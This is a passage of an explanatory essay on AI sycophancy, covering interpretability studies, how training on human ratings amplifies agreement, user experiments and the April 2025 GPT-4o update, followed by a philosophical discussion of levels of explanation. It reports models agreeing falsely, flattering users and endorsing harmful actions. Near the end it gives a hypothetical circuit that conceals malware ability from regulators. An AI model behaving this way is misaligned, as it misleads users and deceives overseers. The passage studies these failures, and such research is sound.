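*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these behaviours share a mechanism. It uses short written exchanges in which a user proposes an answer to an easy problem, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the reply agrees or disagrees, with or without praise. The exchanges include only problems that the model could solve by itself. The paper then applies the method behind persona vectors to find one direction each for false agreement, correct agreement and praise.

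In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was very different from both at every layer. The early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, and only later layers seem to distinguish the two kinds.

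Steering gave similar results. Adding the direction for false agreement increased false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, while the larger of the side effects on correct agreement and praise averaged 1.0 points. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering towards praise increased praise by 38.8 points and had an average side effect of 7.9 points.

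These experiments show that researchers can produce one behaviour without the other, but they don't show what causes either in ordinary use. The model knew all the answers, so it almost never agreed falsely before steering. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried harder questions about popular misconceptions, where 49.8% of the model's outputs agreed with a user's misinformation. The behaviours were still separable there, though less sharply. The results also explain why other researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector. A vector extracted from mixed examples overlaps with several directions and shifts several behaviours at once.

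*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to find which parts matter when a model actually gives in to the user. The test cases were multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

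Patching alone would not distinguish the attention heads that carry the user's opinion from those that help to produce any answer. So the researchers added a control without an opinion, in which they swapped the letters of two options. When the right answer moved from D to B, for example, the model changed its answer to match. Heads that mattered in both cases probably helped to produce answers in general, while those that mattered only when the user had stated an opinion were candidates for carrying it.

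Llama 3.1 8B settled on an answer from layer 17 onwards, but the user's opinion already had an effect around layer 12. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The same heads also mattered for other wordings. Eight of the ten most influential stayed in the top ten when the questions had no lettered options, when the user objected only after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen). But only four did when the user said just "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of the other heads carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that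 these heads suppress it. The evidence for this is less direct because it comes from patching the heads and reading their output with probes. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes heads in Gemma 3 that attend mostly to the later part of such a dialogue, where the user objects. Steering them made the model reverse fewer correct answers.

So the chatbot in the Great Wall example could give in for partly different reasons, depending on whether the user keeps saying "It is visible" or keeps asking "Are you sure?", even though its behaviour would look the same in both transcripts. But Chen and colleagues have not tested long arguments or larger models, so their account doesn't yet cover the tenth message.

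### How training on approval increases agreement

None of this explains why models are inclined to agree in the first place. The usual answer is the training on human ratings, in which a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores the chatbot's replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), this process has a simple idealised form:

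new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training favours reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a misconception 30% of the time, that every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and that β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. A second round of the same training would raise this to 76%. A model that began at 1% would reach only 2.7% after one round, so models that are sure of the correct answer should still rarely agree with the misconception.

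Training can increase only what the reward favours, so the account depends on whether reward models prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts.

This is a large minority, but the reward still favoured correction on most prompts, where training should make a model less sycophantic. The researchers tested this by generating several replies to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward, which acts like stronger training. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, which is a better explanation than the general claim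 that "training on human feedback causes sycophancy", because that claim would have been wrong about most of these prompts.

To explain why the rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the replies are. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer replies that share it.

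### How common sycophancy is

Measuring false agreement is fairly easy if the questions have right answers. Praise is harder, because a compliment that suits a child may be absurd for an engineer. In *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), the measure of excess is

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted),

where the praise warranted rises with how far the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user. When the researchers compared the measure with human labels, it ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one in about 92% of pairs. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge without this framework, managed 70%. People also disagree about what is excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed with the researchers only moderately (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

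By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude's was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. A developer who tested only on questions with right answers would have seen almost no excessive praise.

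Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier for social sycophancy. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions.

The 47% is a share of only the replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model gave such a reply to about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the action in roughly a tenth of the full set. But a chatbot that helps someone forge a signature without commenting on the forgery isn't counted, though many people would call that worse than explicitly endorsing it.

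Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It is useful to measure both, because a chatbot that disagreed with everybody would get a perfect score on a test of sycophancy alone.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they were in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table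 gives the difference that the sycophantic replies made:

| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

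Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had received a reply saying they were wrong, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a reply supporting their side.

A warm tone had no detectable influence on these judgements, and neither did telling participants whether the reply came from a person or an AI system. People trusted the advice less if they thought an AI system had written it, but the advice affected them just as much. Labelling a chatbot as a machine is therefore unlikely to protect its users.

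Participants also liked the chatbot that took their side. In the live chats, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Many described it as objective or fair.

The main weakness is that the experiment had no neutral condition for comparison. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A one-point difference between the groups could arise because the first chatbot made people more self-righteous, because the second made them feel guiltier, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this lack of a neutral condition, and say that people often took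 neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the chatbot that told people off, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, since blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

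The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal problems. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Their preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker. Both effects are small, about a fifth of the usual spread between people. The researchers found no effect on intellectual humility or on how much time people spent with others.

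### Why users reward the answers that harm their judgement

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

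If developers train on such preferences, a loop can form. Users rate agreeable replies highly, the reward model learns to favour them, training makes them more common, and satisfied users come back and supply more ratings. The ratings can't correct the problem because the people giving them don't notice it. If a chatbot wrongly convinces a user that a quarrel was their sister's fault, the user has no reason to press thumbs-down, and the sister, who might, isn't asked for a rating.

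Some links in this loop have stronger evidence than others. Experiments by two groups of researchers show that people prefer sycophantic replies to personal questions. The link from reward to behaviour has direct support, though only for questions with factual answers. It is much less certain that users come back, because Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated intentions after one conversation. The improvement that Anthropic reports suggests that developers can break the loop by using other training signals.

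### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

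OpenAI had not released the update without testing it:

| Check before release | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good results | No test for deciding on a release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it | Whether the replies were good for them |
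| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off | The sessions didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI therefore had to weigh the users' approval against the experts' unease. It sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation fits the account that attributes sycophancy to training on approval. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

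Shapira and colleagues' condition shows how that could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores corrections 0.6 higher than agreeing replies, and that two proposed changes each favour agreement by 0.4. With either change alone, corrections still lead by 0.2, so training makes the model less sycophantic. With both, agreement leads by 0.2 and training makes the model more sycophantic, which testing the changes separately would not reveal.

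The thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to be the most biased. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI as admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What each level could have predicted

A behavioural test would have been the most direct way to catch the problem. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same prompts and compared how often they agreed falsely, praised too much or endorsed bad decisions. The comparison matters because the older version was sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues took the sycophantic replies in their imagined conflicts from a version of GPT-4o that predates the update. Testing only the new version would have revealed sycophancy, but not whether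 the update had made it worse.

The choice of prompts matters too. If praise in GPT-4o varied between topics as much as it does in Claude Sonnet 4.6, tests on chemistry could easily have missed the change. The prompts needed to be about people's lives, but OpenAI says personal advice was not a primary focus at the time.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention any measurements inside the network. In principle, researchers could have checked whether the update had shifted the model's activations towards false agreement or praise, since methods for finding a rough sycophancy direction had existed since 2024. A large shift would have been a reason to look more closely. But the experiments on persona features showed that such a shift doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, so researchers would have needed to know how large a shift was too large. A monitor for false agreement and praise might also have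 missed a model that fuelled anger.

The A/B tests show that testing with real users can fail to catch sycophancy, because the results favoured the sycophantic update. Cheng and colleagues' results imply that this would happen, since people rate sycophantic replies more highly. If users tend to like both good updates and sycophantic ones, their approval can't distinguish between the two, which is another example of equifinality, this time at the interactive level.

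A more informative trial would have measured something other than liking, such as whether people were still willing to apologise after a quarrel or how they felt about their friends some weeks later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as those in the three-week study, researchers need about 16/0.2² = 400 people in each group. ChatGPT has plenty of users, but few companies would want to wait three weeks before each update. This one was in general use for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it.

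The best combination would probably have been the A/B test that OpenAI ran and a behavioural comparison of the finished update with its predecessor, using prompts about personal matters. If sycophancy and approval had risen together, OpenAI would have had a reason to discount the approval. The behavioural comparison alone might have been enough to raise the alarm, but OpenAI had already overruled a warning from its expert testers because users liked the model. It therefore needed both a measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the users' ratings and a reason to distrust those ratings.

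Internal measurements would have been more useful for fixing the sycophancy. If false agreement and praise are as separate in GPT-4o as in the open models, a fix for one could leave the other in place, so developers would need to check both.

### Where the explanations constrain one another

The explanations at the three levels can all be true of the same model: a few attention heads carry the user's opinion into the answer, training on ratings made the model agreeable, and its agreeableness leads users to apologise less. The explanations do more than supplement one another, and of the four senses of reconciliation, they come closest to mutual constraint.

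The mechanistic results suggest that sycophancy isn't a single disposition. If it were, steering a model towards false agreement should also make it flatter people more, but it hardly does. A single sycophancy score then averages different tendencies, so a developer who lowers it can't assume that each has weakened.

Behavioural findings in turn limit what the mechanistic account can explain. Chen and colleagues found the opinion heads using science questions, where the model gives the correct answer once the heads are disabled. Excessive praise is most common in moral discussions, and the model has no stored correct answer to many questions about a quarrel. The opinion heads may be involved there too, but they can't be the whole explanation.

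The interactive findings constrain the training account by showing where the biased ratings could come from. More than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the sycophantic chatbot, yet the reward models favoured correction on 60–70% of the factual prompts. Perhaps people mind being told they are wrong about a fact less than being told they are wrong in a quarrel. If so, training on ratings should increase social sycophancy more than agreement with false claims. Researchers could test this by using the same reward models to score replies to factual and social prompts.

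The sharpest disagreement is within the interactive level, over how much of the harm Cheng and colleagues measured comes from sycophancy itself. Settling this requires an experiment on people rather than a study of the network. Participants would discuss their own conflicts with an affirming, neutral or critical chatbot, then answer the same questions about whether they were right and whether they will apologise.

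The link between training and mechanism is also missing. Researchers could train two copies of an open model, one with users' ratings in the reward and one without, and check whether the ratings strengthen the opinion heads. If disabling those heads removed the difference in false agreement between the copies, then the ratings produce that difference through the heads. If the difference remained, the ratings would be acting through some other part of the network, and Chen and colleagues' account of how models give in would not explain the effect of training on ratings.

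## Reduction, autonomy, integration or pluralism

Suppose researchers ran the missing experiment on sycophancy and found that training on users' ratings strengthens the attention heads that carry the user's opinion. We could then say that the chatbot agrees with users because of those heads, because it has a disposition to agree, or because users rewarded agreement. Philosophers have long debated whether such explanations compete, usually with the mind and the brain as their example.

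Four positions cover most of the debate. Reductionists hold that higher-level explanations are shorthand for the mechanism. Defenders of autonomy hold that higher levels have their own laws, and that scientists should study these first. Integrationists hold that mechanisms are parts of larger mechanisms, so a good explanation connects several levels. Pluralists hold that the right level depends on the purpose of the question.

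### Kim's exclusion argument for reduction

A network computes each layer's activations from earlier ones, so it can seem that a disposition has nothing left to do. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a similar thought about minds into an argument. When Jennie eats a peach, is it because she wants one or because certain neurons fired? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the difficulty as four principles that are each plausible but apparently can't all be true:

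- Some events have mental causes.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- Mental causes are distinct from physical causes.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless independent causes happen to coincide, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house.

Jennie's desire depends on her brain, so the exception for coincidences doesn't apply to her.

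*Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) reconstructs the argument step by step, and the steps also apply to a chatbot. Let M be the state of treating the user's opinion as the answer, and P the exact activations that put the model in that state. Let M* be the later state of being about to agree, and P* the activations that put the model in M*.

1. M appears to cause M*.
2. P* guarantees M*, so M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*.
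3. P is already sufficient for P*, because the network computes the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. M is not the same thing as P, since other activations would also have amounted to treating the user's opinion as the answer.
5. M is not an independent cause either, so it has no work left to do.

Anyone who has a network's weights can check the third step by running the model, whereas for brains that step relies on incomplete physics and neuroscience.

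Kim avoids this problem by denying that M and P are distinct. Jennie's desire can then cause her to eat the peach, because the desire is just the state of her brain. In the same way, "the model is treating the user's opinion as the answer" would be a short way of referring to its activations.

Multiple realisation is a difficulty for reduction because different activations or circuits could produce the same behaviour. Kim answers by splitting what is multiply realised into separate kinds, one for each mechanism. For example, jade is two minerals that share a name, and a law about pain in humans need not hold for Martians whose brains are wired differently. Likewise, if two chatbots give in to users through different circuits, "giving in" may name two phenomena.

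If Kim is right, behaviours that look alike but have different mechanisms should differ under new conditions, as those of the clock and pizza networks did when researchers left the pizza network with a single circle. If chatbots with clearly different circuits for giving in still responded alike to new topics, wordings and kinds of pressure, that would count against reduction. McCoy and colleagues found that all five models they tested did better when the answer was probable text, but nobody has shown that those models use different mechanisms.

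Reductionists want derivation, one of the four senses of reconciliation. To derive an explanation of a whole conversation, they would have to start from the user's brain as well as the network.

### Why the argument would eliminate circuits too

According to Kim's argument, if a lower level contains a sufficient cause, higher levels have no causal role. If this means that circuits, rather than dispositions, cause a chatbot's behaviour, it also rules out the features in those circuits as causes. A feature is a pattern in the activations, which are numbers that a chip stores as electrical charges, so the charges would be the lower-level cause.

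Block makes this objection in general form. If a sufficient cause at one level excluded causes at other levels, causal powers would drain down to the lowest level of physics. Physicists don't know whether there is a lowest level, and if there isn't, nothing would ever cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that the company need not pay damages, because physicists haven't settled whether cancer ever causes death. Since that is absurd, Block rejects the exclusion principle.

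Kim replies that the draining stops wherever a property is identical with an arrangement of parts. If water is H₂O, then water does whatever H₂O does. Block answers that this identity fails when different arrangements produce the same property. Diamond and glass differ in molecular structure, yet both are rigid, and the same law of angular momentum applies to both while they stay rigid. Dividing rigidity into two properties would obscure what the motion of diamond and glass has in common. The same problem arises for a circuit that runs on two makes of chip, so anyone who holds that circuits are causes needs a reply to Kim that doesn't rely on identity.

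### The interventionist reply

Interventionists offer such a reply, based on the view that one thing causes another if changing the first by an intervention would change the second. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) uses this account to argue that a property can have effects even if it depends on lower-level properties without being identical to them. The useful question is then which description of the cause best tracks the effect.

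In an example from Stephen Yablo, which Woodward retells in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and no others. It is shown a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour was sufficient to make it peck, but any other shade of red would have been too. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet is therefore too specific, and saying that it pecked because the target was coloured is too general.

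Yablo makes the idea precise in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, where one candidate cause screens off another when the effect would still have happened if the first had occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because a target that was red but not scarlet would still have made the pigeon peck. The best cause is proportional to its effect, meaning it includes everything the effect needed and nothing more.

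Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a real example. It predicted the year 1995 for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, using an entry in its addition table for numbers ending in 6 and 9. There are at least three ways to describe what caused the final 5:

| Proposed cause | How well it tracks the effect | In the pigeon's case |
|---|---|---|
| The exact activations at that moment | Too specific: quite different text, such as "36+59=", also leads to a 5 | The target was scarlet |
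| The entry for 6 and 9 was active | Well: when researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the year became 1998 | The target was red |
| Some entry in the addition table was active | Too general: most entries lead to a different digit | The target was coloured |

The best description here is at a level between the individual activations and the general ability to add. The activations were sufficient for the 5, just as scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but that is no reason to deny that the table entry caused the 5.

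For some effects, the best cause is a relation between the network's output and something outside the network. Yablo describes somebody who wins a quiz because their beliefs about the subject are correct. They would also have won with other questions and other correct beliefs, so what matters is that the beliefs match the facts. A user's satisfaction with a sycophantic chatbot may work like this. The user would be just as pleased if they held the opposite opinion and the chatbot endorsed that one, but not if only the opinion or only the reply changed. The cause would then be the match between reply and opinion, which a description of the network alone doesn't include.

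Yablo originally held that the claim about scarlet is false because it violates proportionality. Shapiro and Sober object with a simple function in which Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. X didn't have to be 3 for Y to be 6, yet "Y is 6 because X is 3" seems true. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On this view, a causal claim can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as when someone says that the pigeon will peck at any coloured target, or it can be true but leave dependences out, as the claim about scarlet does. An explanation of the year 1995 that lists every activation is incomplete in this second way.

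*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that mental states are not related to brain states as red is to scarlet, partly because a specific property like scarlet can fall under only one general property. The objection also applies to neural networks, since one set of activations can carry several features at once. It counts against Yablo's analogy, but interventionists don't need the analogy, because their test concerns only what happens when someone changes the cause.

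A more worrying objection, from Franklin-Hall (2016) in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, is that the interventionist's criteria recommend explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. For example, "Something happened that makes the model write a 5" is true whenever the model writes a 5, but it doesn't explain why. One could rule out such explanations by requiring that researchers be able to identify the cause without first looking at the effect. The table entry meets this requirement because researchers can see that it is active before the model answers. Even so, proportionality can only be used to rank descriptions that somebody has already thought of, and most of the work is finding good ones.

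### Autonomy and the argument from complex systems

The interventionist reply allows higher-level causes. Defenders of autonomy want more, namely that one can study the higher level without knowing much about the lower one. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, and *Autonomy generalised* explain how this could be possible. Lower-level details do affect the outcome, but once we know the higher-level facts, further details may make no difference. If E is the effect, M the higher-level state and P any detailed state that amounts to M, then

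probability of E given M and P = probability of E given M.

This resembles closure, except that the effect need not be a later state of the summary. According to *Autonomy generalised*, autonomy can also be partial, meaning that only some of the details still matter.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply a stronger version to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare networks to the weather and also argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could presumably be far smaller. Any explanation short enough to understand will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

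Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to mechanistic interpretability's poor record. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. Researchers spent months identifying parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Models also often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that organisation matters more than individual components. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty.

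The argument from size is partly convincing. A study of curve detection in InceptionV1 described 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. At three sentences per 50,000 parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would need 60 million sentences, enough to fill about 6,000 long books. Nobody could hold all that in mind. But people use libraries they could never read in full, and someone who wants to explain one behaviour may need only a few pages.

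The point about unusual cases also counts against the alternative, because a single direction for honesty compresses the model much more than a circuit diagram does and so should miss even more such cases. The record has improved a little since the essay appeared in May 2025. For example, researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find persona features that can produce or suppress emergent misalignment.

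The most common reply to the comparison with weather is that researchers can measure and alter a network exactly. Kästner and Crook had already given this reply in 2024, to critics who pointed out that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain. Researchers know an artificial network's architecture, learning algorithm, training data and weights. They can carry out any experiment they can think of and record all the results. They can even build networks that are easier to study. They can also rerun a network on the same input with one value changed, whereas meteorologists can't rerun a day's weather with one molecule moved.

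Exact access removes one obstacle, missing information, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are mostly worried about having too much. Lindsey and colleagues had complete access to Claude 3.5 Haiku and still got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Exact access does let researchers check higher-level descriptions. If someone claims that a direction represents honesty, others can alter it and see whether the model becomes less honest or just less coherent.

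The two sides are also closer than the essay's title suggests. Kästner and Crook count the search for patterns across many neurons as mechanistic interpretability, since it identifies internal parts and what they do. On that view, Hendrycks and Hiscott are defending mechanistic explanation at a higher level. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* instead defends starting with behaviour, as do Friedman and Duede.

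Defenders of autonomy require little more than consistency between the levels. Their position would be weaker if internal details kept improving predictions that already used the best higher-level variables. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a partial example, because the model's spotless behavioural record didn't show what it would do if it failed to recognise a test. Adding "recognises the test" to the higher-level variables could restore some autonomy, but Anthropic's researchers had to change the model's activations to measure how much that variable mattered.

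### What "emergence" adds

People who defend higher-level explanations often say that a model's abilities are emergent. In AI research, the word usually means that an ability is missing from smaller models and present in larger ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

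Some of these jumps depend on how researchers score answers. Suppose every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for fully correct answers then correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right, which looks much more like steady improvement.

For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a new, shorter description of the system, using variables that predict its behaviour and screen off the details. Emergence does not have to be sudden. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which describes a flow without following individual molecules. Evidence of emergence could include a reorganisation as the system grows, a compressed internal representation that the system uses, or a small set of basic elements that it combines in many ways.

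They add that claims of emergence need stricter evidence for trained systems than for physical ones. Nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage under pressure, so this property emerges from how its atoms interact. But training adjusts every weight in a language model to fit its data, and could in principle build an ability piece by piece, with no simpler organisation behind it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a test score, so they have to look inside the model.

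OthelloGPT, a network that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. This representation seems to be one candidate for the kind of compressed description that Krakauer and colleagues want, but they see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. They also note that another study described the representation as a large bag of rules of thumb.

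Their definition makes claims of autonomy easier to test, but it means that emergence doesn't justify ignoring mechanisms. It is also compatible with reduction, because a property that is emergent in this sense can still be derived from the parts. The closed summary of the simulated naming game is an example, since Flint and colleagues derived its equation from the game's rules and the choices of single agents.

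### Integration and nested mechanisms

Philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel drew on biology to develop a different picture, in which the parts of a mechanism have mechanisms of their own. An explanation of a reflex can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, but the firing can itself be explained by ion channels opening and closing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up". To explain sycophantic agreement in this way, one would look down at the attention heads that carry the user's opinion, around at how they interact with heads that carry the correct answer, and up at the conversation in which the user keeps objecting.

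On this basis, Williams and colleagues call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading at best. Researchers already use behaviour to measure the effects of an intervention. They also need it earlier, to establish what needs explaining, and later, to choose between possible mechanisms. Behaviour can help with that choice because different algorithms handle unusual cases differently and fail in different ways, such as by producing sums that are off by exactly ten.

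In the nested picture, a disposition such as "gives in to insistent users" describes the behaviour of the whole model. The mechanistic account explains how circuits produce this behaviour, while the interactive account can take it as given and explain a conversation with the model and the user as its parts. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that mechanistic interpretability is not reductionist, since mechanisms exist at many levels and the lower ones are no more real than the others.

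Even naming an internal part of a network can require looking beyond that part. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the pattern of activations, from its content, what the pattern stands for. Philosophers disagree about whether content depends on the inputs that activate the pattern, the behaviour it produces, the training examples or its relations to other patterns. Someone who calls a pattern an "annoyance feature" takes a position on this, perhaps without noticing.

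Kästner and Crook defend mechanistic work as a route to general understanding. They argue that collecting explanations of single outputs won't reveal how a system works as a whole, any more than recording electrical activity on the scalp reveals the structure of the brain. Researchers need to coordinate their methods, as biologists do, and rule out rival explanations. For example, the apparent curve detectors in InceptionV1 might have been responding to particular curved objects, so researchers tested them with artificial curves in various colours, with and without filling. The detectors responded to all of them.

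They also expect findings from one model to help with others, because a hard task may have only a few efficient solutions. The evidence from research on sycophancy is mixed, since the user's opinion was spread over more attention heads in some models than in others.

That result points to the main objection to integration, which is that networks may not divide into parts with stable functions. A liver does much the same thing every day, but an attention head may contribute to many unrelated tasks, and other heads may take over when researchers disable it. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be the ones engineers designed, and that networks divide into parts to varying degrees, which only research can determine. Training is also hard to integrate because, although it explains why a model has particular circuits, it is the process that produced the network rather than a larger mechanism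 that contains it. It therefore has no obvious place in the hierarchy of nested mechanisms.

Integrationists take reconciliation to mean mainly that explanations at different levels constrain each other. Their position would be weakened if findings at one level rarely narrowed the options at another. In one such case, Hase and colleagues found that the location of a fact hardly helped to predict where an edit would work. Guo and colleagues had more success using what the parts do as well as where they are. It would be much worse for integration if the effect of every part turned out to depend on the state of all the others, because the lower level would then have no stable parts to study.

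### Pluralism and the purpose of the question

Pluralists doubt that there is one correct way to divide a system into levels. Angelou finds that Marr's levels are not cleanly separate and proposes a pragmatist approach to studying language models. If researchers choose where to draw the boundaries between levels, it makes sense to draw them to suit the question being asked.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose the right size. Many take this to mean that they haven't yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single true set, and recommend judging each set by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They combine this pluralism with the nested picture, so the positions overlap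 in practice.

Their best illustration concerns deception. They imagine three circuits that make a model withhold information:

- One detects regulators and conceals the model's ability to write malware.
- One withholds the home addresses of public figures.
- One withholds a diagnosis from a user who reports sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, and sends them to emergency care.

A mechanistic method might classify all three circuits as the same kind of concealment. But developers should remove only the one that deceives regulators, because whether concealment is acceptable depends on who is asking, what they are entitled to know and what will happen to them. Grouping the circuits together is therefore enough for detecting concealment, but not for deciding what to remove.

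Kelly is less willing to leave several accounts side by side. People describe language models as systems for predicting sequences, as collections of circuits or as something like minds. Kelly thinks they disagree about the level of description rather than the facts. On this view, calling a model a pattern-matcher is accurate but doesn't explain its particular behaviour, and a list of circuits is no more a theory of the model than a parts list is a theory of an engine. Kelly wants a theory at a middle level that would make the three accounts complementary. A pluralist can welcome such a theory and still doubt that it would serve every purpose.

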